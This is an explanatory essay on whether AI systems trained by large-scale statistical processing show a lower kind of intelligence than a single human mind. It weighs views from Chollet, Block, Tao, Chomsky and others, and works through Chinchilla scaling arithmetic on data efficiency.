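# Can statistical processing on a huge scale produce useful intelligence that still falls short of one human mind?

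## The argument and the background it needs

Nearly all current artificial intelligence works by statistical processing: a system finds regularities in a large body of examples and uses them to predict or produce new cases. The chatbots, coding assistants and research agents of 2026 all came out of this method, on a scale that no person could match by reading or practising. Some observers conclude that the results are useful and also second-rate. On their view a machine can become good at a great many things through sheer quantity and still lack what an ordinary judge or doctor brings to work. Set out in premises, the argument runs like this:

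1. AI systems get their abilities by processing far more samples than any person ever meets.
2. Abilities gained in this way are useful.
3. They are of a lower kind than the intelligence of a single human mind.
4. High-stakes roles, meaning posts in which one wrong decision can cost lives, liberty or an institution, need the higher kind.

The conclusion is that systems that rely on statistical processing on a huge scale cannot fill high-stakes roles. "Samples" here means both the examples a system learns from and the attempts it makes at a problem before somebody keeps one.

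The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone, however the abilities came about. The claim about samples matters because it is the usual reason for believing that the abilities are of a lower kind. On this reasoning, anything that needs most of the internet to learn to write can't be very intelligent. The claim about usefulness is a concession that separates this view from the view that AI is a sham. A critic can therefore deny that how an ability was acquired determines how good it is, or deny that judges, doctors and commanders need the higher kind of intelligence for their work. Defenders of premise 4 usually reply that this work requires "judgement", which the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith contrasts with "reckoning", his word for calculation.

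The word "cannot" can also mean either "cannot yet" or "never could". Anyone can test the claim that present systems cannot yet do something, and it may become false with the next release. A failed test does little to support the claim that the method never could, since a later system built the same way may pass. Andrew Ng, in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, takes the modest position that today's models are far less general than people, though he expects rapid progress. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, go further. They argue that a language model is not a user of language in the human sense and that "in its current probabilistic form, it can never be one". (Their subject is language, not the work of judges, and "current" leaves open the possibility that a different form could succeed.) Futrell and Mahowald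 (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to fellow language scientists, call the common move from "cannot yet" to "never could" the "As Good As it Gets Assumption".

### From predicted words to working agents

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It reads and writes in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. Common words get a token to themselves and rarer ones break up: in an example from van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook, "Leiden" becomes "Lei" and "den". The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given everything before it. Treating each word as one token:

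P(the cat sat) = P(the) × P(cat | the) × P(sat | the cat)

A good model of English gives "the cat sat" a much higher probability than "sat cat the". Older systems estimated the probability of each word, given the words before it, by counting. To find the chance of "sat" after "cat", a program counted how often "cat sat" occurred in a corpus and divided by the number of times "cat" occurred. This method fails with longer contexts because most long sequences of words never appear in any corpus. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a single zero makes the whole product zero.

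Current models replace the table of counts with a neural network, in effect a huge formula whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, can exceed a trillion. Developers collect a corpus, often trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and run the network over it. At each point the network gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of one quarter gives a penalty of 1.39, and a probability of one half gives 0.69. The program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, then repeats the process. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer at each point is the next token in the text. To predict well across both chemistry textbooks and detective stories, a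 network has to learn grammar and a good deal of fact.

This stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text but is poor at conversation. According to *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), the public ignored GPT-3 but was astonished by ChatGPT, a further-trained version of it. The further training uses examples of instructions paired with good answers, and then people's preferences between different answers.

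The next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can score. The model attempts a mathematics problem several times. A verifier checks whether each answer is right and gives the attempt a reward, such as +1 or −1. Training then makes the better attempts more probable. For code, the verifier can run the program. The technique works partly because, as van Duijn and colleagues observe, recognising a good output is usually easier than producing one.

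Reinforcement learning of this kind matters a lot to the argument because its reward doesn't depend on what people have written. A correct solution that no person has ever thought of earns the same +1 as the one in the textbook, whereas pretraining penalizes the network whenever it gives a low probability to what somebody wrote. The popular picture of a machine that averages its corpus therefore fits the base model better than the finished product. Premise 1 still holds because both stages use enormous numbers of samples, but many of the samples in reinforcement learning are the model's own attempts.

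A finished model produces output only when something calls it. To make it act, developers wrap it in a harness, which is ordinary code that gives the model a goal and carries out the commands the model writes, such as searching the web or running a program. The harness then calls the model again with the results, and repeats this until the task is done. An agent is a model plus a harness. The model's parameters normally stay fixed while the agent works, and the agent adapts through the text that accumulates in the model's input. Several agents can also divide a job, for example with one planning while others write and check.

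By December 2026, such agents can do much that a 2023 chatbot could not. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, dates the change in his own work to November 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 became the first model to give him results that were right by default in the company's coding agent. By April 2026 Anthropic had Claude Mythos, which could find security holes in software and work out how to exploit them. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. AI systems have also proved mathematical conjectures that had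 been open for decades. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Capability and general competence

None of this yet answers premise 3, because a system can have many achievements and still be somewhat narrow. Capability means being able to do a given task to a given standard, however the ability came about, while general competence means being able to handle new kinds of task and situation without preparation for them. A bread machine can bake a decent loaf, and may do it more reliably than its owner. But a competent cook can make dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen with half the ingredients missing and a guest who turns out to be allergic to nuts. Buying a rice cooker and an ice-cream maker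 as well adds capabilities, but doesn't obviously add up to the general competence of a cook.

Ng describes how frontier models are made in much this way. Training on the public web gave them breadth that no earlier technology had, but further gains took more work. To make a model do well in a niche of finance or healthcare, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of specialised data and clean it. To make it operate a web browser, they may build many simulated environments for it to practise in. Ng points out that a person who has read and practised far less still generalises to a much wider range of tasks.

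Tests on real work support the same conclusion. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its staff's jobs, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and Mantell and Stewart summed up the result in October as "not yet". In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Abilities can be uneven even within one field. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a trained model.

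This is decent evidence for "cannot yet" but weaker evidence for a difference in kind, partly because the kitchen comparison understates what a language model can do. A bread machine will never make soup, whereas a single language model does thousands of things, including some that nobody trained it for, and Ng accepts that it can generalise to this limited extent. Each capability that developers add also leaves fewer situations for which the model is unprepared. Accumulated capabilities alone might be enough for a job made up mostly of familiar situations. The argument is strongest where the situations that matter most are ones the model is unprepared for.

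### The quarrel over statistics

The dispute is older than chatbots. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) defended the argument's first two premises. Language researchers had once relied on the Brown Corpus, a million words of English. In 2006 Google released frequency counts from a trillion words of unfiltered web text, and the three Google researchers judged that the millionfold gain in size outweighed the misspellings and broken sentences. They reported that in speech recognition and translation, simple models with a lot of data invariably beat more elaborate models with less. Translation systems at the time consisted mostly of huge tables of memorised phrases.

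Halevy and colleagues' best example comes from photography. James Hays and Alexei Efros had worked on removing an unwanted car or person from a picture and filling the hole with pixels from other photographs. The same algorithm did poorly with a corpus of thousands of photographs but quite well with millions. Halevy and colleagues explained such jumps by saying that people care to make only a finite number of distinctions, so for many tasks a billion or so examples come close to covering everything needed. Premise 3 looks rather plausible for systems like these, because most people wouldn't call looking things up in a vast table intelligence.

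Noam Chomsky, the linguist who holds that grammar grows from an inborn system of rules, thought the statistical approach had the wrong goal. At a symposium at MIT in 2011, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked him about the turn to statistics. In the transcript, Language Log's *Keynote Panel*, Chomsky answers that the field had invented a new notion of success, "approximating unanalyzed data". He said that someone who filmed enough bees swarming and ran statistics on the tapes would predict the next swarm better than bee scientists can, but that the scientists wouldn't care because they aren't after that kind of prediction. He made the same point about physics in an interview with Katz (2012), *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*, saying that a computer fed endless video of the view from a window would make better predictions than the physics department but explain nothing.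 He allowed that the approach had practical value, for instance in a search engine.

Peter Norvig, one of the three Google authors, replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He accepted that engineering success does not prove a theory right but counted it as evidence that something is working. He also revisited Chomsky's 1957 example of "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words backwards, two strings that no English speaker had met before, of which only the first is grammatical. Norvig trained a crude statistical model on books from 1800 to 1954, which predate the sentence's publication, and the model rated the grammatical version about 10,000 times more probable. He conceded that a model which looks back only a fixed number of words cannot handle all of English, since a speaker can always put one more "ever" between "she never" and "fiddles".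 But Chomsky had attributed this limitation of one simple type of model to statistical models in general.

Much of this exchange concerns what scientists learn from a statistical model. Premise 3 depends on a separate question, whether the model itself understands anything. A machine that predicts bee behavior might do so very well and still teach biologists nothing. *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a later New York Times essay by Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), addresses the machine directly. It contrasts the human mind with the chatbot, which it calls "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". According to the essay, the mind works with small amounts of information and looks for explanations, while the chatbot takes in huge amounts of data and extrapolates the most likely answer. The three did not deny that chatbots are useful, and Fortune (2023) quotes them calling the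 chatbots "marvels of machine learning". The essay contains the first three of the four premises in outline.

Bolhuis and colleagues restate the case against language models and add experiments in which models learned backward English about as well as ordinary English. They take this to show that the models lack the human language faculty. They may be right, but being able to learn more kinds of pattern than a child can is odd evidence of a *lower* ability.

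Futrell and Mahowald attack the step from premise 1 to premise 3. They use the name "String Statistics Strawman" for the argument that models cannot capture language because they train on strings of words and surface statistics cannot capture language. They argue that this inference fails just as it would for people, who learn language from sound but are not limited to representing sounds. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out what it represents, and those who have looked report hierarchical grammatical structure, some of it shared across languages. Futrell and Mahowald concede that these inner parses are sometimes wrong and do not always generalise as people's do, but they seem clearly right that the inference fails. How much a system learned from its samples is then a question for experiment, but experiments can't settle whether the result is of a lower kind until somebody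 says what "lower" means.

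## What "low-level intelligence" could mean

People who call the intelligence of AI systems low-level could mean at least four different things, and they seldom say which:

- Slow learning: the system needs far more examples than a person does to reach the same skill at a new task.
- Ad hoc means: the system gets its answers from stored solutions, brute search or tricks that happen to fit the case, and not from principles that it could apply elsewhere.
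- Narrow range: the system can do a smaller share of the relevant tasks than a person can.
- Low rank: a single scale of intelligence orders all minds, and the system stands below an ordinary adult on it.

An intelligence can easily be low-level in one of these senses but not in another. A one-year-old picks up words from very few examples but can do almost nothing unaided, so babies do well on learning and badly on range. A student who has memorised ten years of past papers may pass in every subject by recalling answers rather than understanding the material. Evidence for one reading is therefore weak evidence for the others, and much of the public dispute seems to involve people defending one reading with facts that bear on another.

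### Learning from little

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gave the most exact version of the idea of slow learning. It defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills and treats skill as only the result. When a person plays strong chess, we can infer intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it using abilities that could be applied to many other tasks. We can't make the same inference about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because its programmers built in its chess knowledge.

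Leaving out some averaging, each task adds this much to a system's score:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet measures the last three quantities in lengths of computer programs, relative to the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the fraction of that program that the system in effect contains before training begins. Experience is the relevant information that is new to the system, added up over the whole of training and divided by the program's length. Repeated examples therefore count against a learner only if it still needs them. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the program still to be written, given the starting system and the shortest program that did perfectly in training. It is zero when the behaviour that worked in training is good enough afterwards.

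Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task of difficulty 0.6. Both start with priors of 0.1, and value and skill are both set at 1. The first learner needs experience of 0.5, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The second learns more slowly and needs experience of 2.9, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 2.9) = 0.2.

Chollet complained that AI developers can "buy" skill, either by building in prior knowledge, as IBM did, or by using more data. He imagines a program that stores a good action for every situation it has met and handles a new situation by finding the nearest stored one. With unlimited training data, this program could master any video game, but its ability to generalise would never improve because that depends only on how it measures nearness. In 2019 he thought deep learning systems were much like this.

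This is the best available link from premise 1 to premise 3, but it is weaker than it seems. Irrelevant knowledge barely lowers a system's score in the formula, so a model that had read trillions of tokens would still score well on a truly unfamiliar game if it picked up the game from three examples. It is hard to find out how much of the reading was relevant. Nobody can simply calculate it, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet's practical substitute is ARC, a set of visual puzzles that call for little prior knowledge. It is also unclear whether to call the training process or the finished network intelligent. In Chollet's scheme, the training process is the intelligent system, and the finished network is its product and not itself intelligent. This suits a network that plays one game, but it suits an agent less well, because an agent's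 finished network goes on adapting to its task.

Chollet doesn't present this as the only correct definition. In *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about his proposal, one speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of it.

Others reject the link between slow learning and low intelligence altogether. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but the quicker learner would be the better choice if one of them had to learn bridge by next month, and high-stakes posts sometimes require learning that fast. Elisa Freschi objects, in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial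 General Intelligence Here?*, that the gap between an infant and a language model is too large to be a difference of pace. She thinks the easiest explanation is that a baby recognises a pattern where a model relies on sheer volume. That may be the easiest explanation, but the size of the gap can't establish it, and the grammatical structure that researchers have found inside language models counts against it.

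### Tricks and stored answers

In December 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao doubted that current tools could reach anything like genuine general intelligence, but proposed that they were acquiring "artificial general cleverness". He defines this as the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. Those means may be random, reliant on brute computation, ungrounded or fallible, and they may be either impossible to interpret or traceable to similar tricks in the training data. They can still succeed at a widening range of tasks when strict checks filter out the failures, at a scale beyond any individual. Tao compares the let-down of seeing how these tools work to learning how a magician did a trick. He adds that cleverness and intelligence are much more separate in AI tools than in people, where they tend to go together somewhat.

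Tao thinks these tools can do a broad range of things, but by unsophisticated methods. Some of his reasons, such as fallibility and lack of grounding, are defects in anyone's thinking. He also cites opacity and the reuse of existing tricks, but nobody can read a proof off a mathematician's brain either, and much respectable mathematics reuses tricks from elsewhere. People have long been disappointed in this way by AI. Chollet quotes Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, on the chorus of critics who said "that's not thinking" each time a program managed something new. He mostly sides with the critics, because he thinks the programmers had done the thinking.

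In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block uses an imaginary machine to argue that intelligence depends on how answers are produced, as well as on whether they are right. Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in an hour. A very large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's remarks make sense throughout, and stores the list in the machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that open with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, picks one and types its fourth line, and so on. The machine would pass any one-hour Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation alone. Yet Block judges that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since one of the programmers thought of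 any good pun it makes.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. He allows that Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could be fully intelligent, and his argument requires only that at least one kind of process not count as intelligent. He says his machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, but admits that he can't say much about what the richness consists in. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, finds the evidence of the machine's stupidity in its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner workings. Block still seems right that a perfect transcript would not settle whether the machine was intelligent for someone who knew about the list.

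In the Daily Nous discussion, Tim Maudlin uses the table against Chen and colleagues, and adds that language models prove an unintelligent system with generally good outputs needn't be larger than the visible universe. He assumes that the models are unintelligent, but the size of the table is evidence against this. A table covering conversations of 1,000 tokens, with ten sensible continuations at each point, needs 10^1,000 entries. A model with a trillion parameters has only 10^12 numbers, so it can't be storing the conversations. It must compute its replies in some way that covers cases nobody wrote down.

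The method could still be poor, something like Chollet's search for the nearest stored situation. But Block explicitly allows that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children have theirs and not their parents'. He objects that the lookup machine echoes what somebody else has thought, which is hard to say of a proof nobody had thought of. Defenders of the ad hoc reading would have to argue, as Tao does, that the ingredients were familiar and the search was long.

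### How wide a range

To say that a system has a narrow range, one needs a list of tasks and some idea of how much each matters. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks, with performance on each task running from 0 to 1. The definition involves no hidden quantity called intelligence that explains the results, but it depends heavily on the choice of distribution. If a model scores 0.9 on written work and 0.1 on housework, and the two count equally, its generality is 0.5. If written work makes up nine tenths of the total, the same model's generality is 0.82. The paper also warns that an average can conceal how a system fails, since one model may fail only on the hardest tasks and another only on trivial ones, yet both get the same score.

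Chen and colleagues argue that current models already have general intelligence, using a common informal definition of it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They say any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people clearly qualify and pocket calculators clearly don't. We judge other people to be intelligent from their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and some models now perform at levels comparable to those of human experts. They think the objections hold machines to a higher standard than people. When critics object that models don't set their own goals, Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers to any question, would be intelligent even if it never started a conversation. They answer the objection that models lack bodies by noting that Stephen Hawking's physical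 limitations didn't reduce his intelligence.

In a reply on Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do but dismiss physical skills as an anthropocentric demand, even though humans can also control their bodies. Will Conner thinks a generally intelligent system might have to carry knowledge from one domain to another and form new goals in new situations, in which case the Oracle wouldn't qualify.

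In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus dispute the evidence that artificial general intelligence has arrived. They argue that the term originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that benchmark scores show little of that. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but where evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment and the models tended to give confident verdicts. Some of their other evidence is already dated. They discounted AI proofs of problems posed by Paul Erdős partly because some of those problems were merely obscure, but AI systems have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

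On written tasks, Chen and colleagues have the stronger argument about range. A single model drafts contracts, debugs software and explains enzymes in dozens of languages, and no single person does. If range means what a system can do today, a person has less of it than the model. But people *could* learn to do a wide range of things, or cope with them on first meeting them. Defenders of premise 3 should probably define range that way, which makes their claim one about learning again. That definition also better fits Epoch AI's finding that no model had yet met its standard for employees, since an office is full of small things that nobody prepared the model for.

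### Whether there is one scale

The remaining reading, low rank, is the most natural way to hear the phrase "a lower kind of intelligence". It needs a scale that ranks both humans and machines. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel deny that there is one. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are vastly many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others. Combining these results into one number requires weights. If Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they say, an about equally plausible Model Y will give it a very different number.

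They call human intelligence "familiar" and the intelligence of AI systems "strange", meaning that its strengths and weaknesses fall in patterns we aren't used to. A strange intelligence may be superhuman in one area and hopeless in another, or mix real insight with mistakes that hardly any person would make. On their view, an image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle shows only that it has a blind spot. People fall for optical illusions, have tiny working memories and can't work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nobody thinks this makes them unintelligent. The same reasoning gives enthusiasts cause for caution, because although language models can beat the human average on IQ tests, their scores don't necessarily indicate the same things about their other abilities as a person's scores would.

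*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (David Krakauer, 2026), a statistical study from the same spring, seems at first to contradict them. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. To measure this, they find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between people, which typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance. Krakauer applied the method to language models, with benchmarks as the tests. His data covered 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores were missing. Nineteen models had complete scores on five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among those models, a single weighted sum accounted for 90 per cent of the variance.

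Part of that is progress, because later models are better at everything. So Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model stood above or below the line. The factor still accounted for 77 per cent. After he removed the general factor, scores in hard mathematics and science were correlated, as were scores in arithmetic and programming, and models that were relatively strong in one pair tended to be relatively weak in the other. He also reports that the factor accounted for less, 64 per cent, in the newest group of models on a slightly different set of tests, but that group contained only four models, too few to support a conclusion.

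A factor this strong suggests that we can rank language models against one another, at least on tests like these. It doesn't show how they compare with people, because Krakauer's sample included none. It also doesn't show that a single underlying capacity produces the scores. The models learned from much the same text, and their developers aim at the same benchmarks. Either could make their scores rise and fall together.

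Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem right, then, about the comparison that premise 3 needs. Their conclusion still allows some comparisons. If one system is worse than another at every task somebody cares about, any sensible weighting will rank it lower. Chatbots were roughly in that position relative to educated adults not many years ago, but they no longer are. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the Nature comment, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and concludes that the answer to the comment's title is yes in one sense and no in another.

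### Three hard cases

Block's machine, a chess engine such as Deep Blue, and an ant colony all strike most people as less intelligent than a person, but for different reasons.

| | Learning | Means | Range | Rank against a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's machine | None | Stored answers only | As wide as conversation | Equal by its replies, nowhere by its workings |
| Chess engine | None in Deep Blue's case | Search plus built-in knowledge | One game | Higher at chess, lower on any broad weighting |
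| Ant colony | Quick to find a new route, never takes up a new kind of task | Simple rules, reused for many jobs | Foraging, building, defence, care of young | Lower on any weighting that favours human tasks |

Block's machine shows the risk of judging intelligence by range, because it can talk about any subject without having learned anything. The chess engine is the standard example of narrow AI. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel put it, the cleverest chess program couldn't find its way to city hall. But we can't tell from superhuman play at a board game how a program chooses its moves. Cameron Buckner points out on Daily Nous that the Go program AlphaGo still played at the level of a skilled human when its developers switched off its ability to look ahead, so it was choosing moves by something closer to a trained eye than to brute search.

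How intelligent ants are depends on whether we assess a single ant or the whole colony. A colony can settle on the shorter of two paths to food although no ant compares them. Ants on the short path get back sooner, so scent builds up there faster and draws more ants along it. Each ant follows a simple rule, and together they solve a problem that a single ant can't represent.

### One mind or many

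Premise 3 compares AI systems with a *single* human mind, and that choice needs a defence too. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and each copy draws on the writing of millions of people. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines three useful terms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser intellects that together vastly outperform anything that exists now across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

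Someone who accepts premise 3 can't say that present systems even approach the speed form, because that form requires a mind that can do whatever a person can, as well as speed. They can still say that present systems approach the collective form, since its parts may have modest abilities. Perhaps the most coherent version of the whole view is that bulk processing yields something like an organisation of mediocre members, which gets through a lot of work without a first-rate mind in it. This version isn't very reassuring, since human institutions already do things that no member could do alone, and Bostrom argued that any of the three forms could in time develop the technology to create the other two. Chollet notes that companies, markets and science as an institution all fit widely accepted definitions of intelligence, and that we withhold the word because they aren't enough like us.

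Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans think it is a mistake to compare a large model with a person. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025), they group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as ways for people to use information that others have gathered. On this account, asking whether a language model is less intelligent than a human being is like asking whether a library is less intelligent than a librarian. The analogy fits a base model well but fits the agents of 2026 badly because, unlike a library, they can run their own experiments and write new proofs.

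A fair comparison would at least give both sides the same kinds of help. A judge relies on statutes, precedents, clerks and a court of appeal, and nobody expects her to have worked out contract law by herself. Comparing her, with all that help, to a model with none would be as unfair as comparing a thousand cooperating agents to one person working alone. A single unaided mind is the right standard mainly when a decision can't wait for anyone else and nothing on record resembles the situation. A ship's captain at night may be in that position, and so may a surgeon who finds something during an operation that wasn't on the scan.

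## Learning from far more examples than a person ever sees

A surgeon who finds something the scan didn't show draws on a few thousand operations and some years of reading, while a language model asked about the same finding draws on more text than she could read in thousands of lifetimes. Premise 1 is plainly true of these two. Premise 3 also needs the claim that a mind that requires so much reading is a worse mind. Whether that's true depends on what the reading does for the model and how much the surgeon had learned before she opened her first textbook.

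### How breadth turns into ability

Broad data helps because a model can combine the patterns it learns. Suppose a corpus covers 1,000 subjects, 50 kinds of document and 20 languages. That makes a million combinations, most of which never appear in the corpus, such as a sonnet in Icelandic about bicycle repair. A network that learned each combination separately would fail at nearly all the missing ones. Separate patterns for subject, form and language lower the penalty on far more texts, so training favours them, and the finished model can often produce a combination that was absent from its training data. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that more pretraining makes a model better at everything, "more or less uniformly".

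When developers add specialised data for a niche, they are bringing the task "into distribution", which means making it resemble what the model has trained on. Reinforcement learning can do this only if the model sometimes succeeds. In a thousand attempts, a model that gets a task right once in 500 tries will produce about two successes to reinforce, while one with a one-in-ten-million chance will almost certainly produce none. Developers therefore pay experts to write out solutions for the model to train on first, so that it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

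The practice is also slow because the feedback carries so little information. An attempt may run to many thousands of tokens and be marked only right or wrong, which is at most one bit. A student who gets a proof wrong usually hears which line was wrong and why. If her tutor said only yes or no, she would also need a great many attempts, and her intelligence would not be the only reason.

### The size of the gap

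Patel set out the comparison between people and machines in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person who hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour will have met some 200 million by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At 10 trillion the model has had about 50,000 times as much language as the person, and at 100 trillion about 500,000 times as much. (Counting words as tokens makes the gap look slightly too big, but with ratios like these it hardly matters.)

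Models also need many examples beyond those in pretraining. According to Patel, each further skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example solutions, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. Companies that supply this work advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a model in reinforcement learning attempts each task hundreds to thousands of times. Patel thinks AI has improved mainly because developers have widened and improved the data, and he doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of it.

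He supports this by observing that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Data leaks out through a model's public answers, which rivals can collect and train on, while the details of the training method stay private. So if rivals catch up quickly, data must account for most of a model's ability. This is suggestive, but methods can spread too, because rivals publish and rediscover them and engineers change jobs.

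In his interview with Patel, Sutskever made the more general claim that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He thought this was obvious and gave no measurement, but he gave a reason to think the human advantage lies in learning itself. Evolution might explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, because our ancestors depended on both for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anybody for them, and people learn those quickly and reliably too. He concluded that people may "just have better machine learning, period".

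Sutskever doesn't think that machines must always need far more examples than people do. He takes human learning as proof that better learning is possible, and says he has ideas about the missing principle but can't discuss them publicly. He has a stake in this view, because his company is built on the hope of finding something new. Still, his claim supports the view that machines can't yet learn as well as people, rather than that they never could.

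### Would a bigger model need less data?

Larger models learn more from each token. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while Patel estimates that current frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is roughly equivalent to one parameter, which is a very loose comparison, machines may learn slowly only because they are too small.

There is a formula for testing this idea. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually known by the name of its model, Chinchilla, fitted the results of more than 400 training runs with

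loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Loss is the average penalty for wrong predictions. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, where A sets how large that loss is and a sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B and b do the same for the extra loss from limited data.

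Start with a model that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens. Raising N by 1% lowers the size term by about a% of itself, while cutting D by 1% raises the data term by about b% of itself. At the best split these two changes cancel:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term therefore equals b/a times the data term, and the whole avoidable loss is (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now make the model infinitely large. The size term vanishes, and the data term alone may be as big as both terms were before. Call the smaller amount of data that gives the same loss D′:

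B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

Cancelling B and rearranging gives the saving:

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the published constants, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the data needed falls by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth of the data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart, fitted the formula again, and found that the original fit was faulty. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding b to two decimal places made the published version worse. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) has another set of constants, fitted on the assumption that a and b are equal.

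| Constants | a | b | Data saved by an infinitely large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Chinchilla, before rounding | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.3527 | 0.3527 | 7.1 times |

The result barely changes because the two exponents are always close to each other, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) treats as the key finding of the original work. When the exponents are equal, model size and data each account for half of the avoidable loss. If the half due to size were removed, the half due to data could double without raising the total. Because loss falls so slowly with data, the model could then reach the same loss with a seventh of the data.

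Patel's rough figure of ten is therefore fair. With the 2024 constants, a gap of 50,000 would shrink to about 7,000. A model only twenty times larger, which is roughly brain-sized by the loose equation above, would shrink the gap by a factor of about four.

The calculation assumes the model started from the best split. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that developers train many models on far more than the optimal 20 or so tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run. Such a model would gain more from being larger. If it has had ten times the optimal data, the same formula gives a saving of about 29. This is a real correction to Patel, but most of the gap remains.

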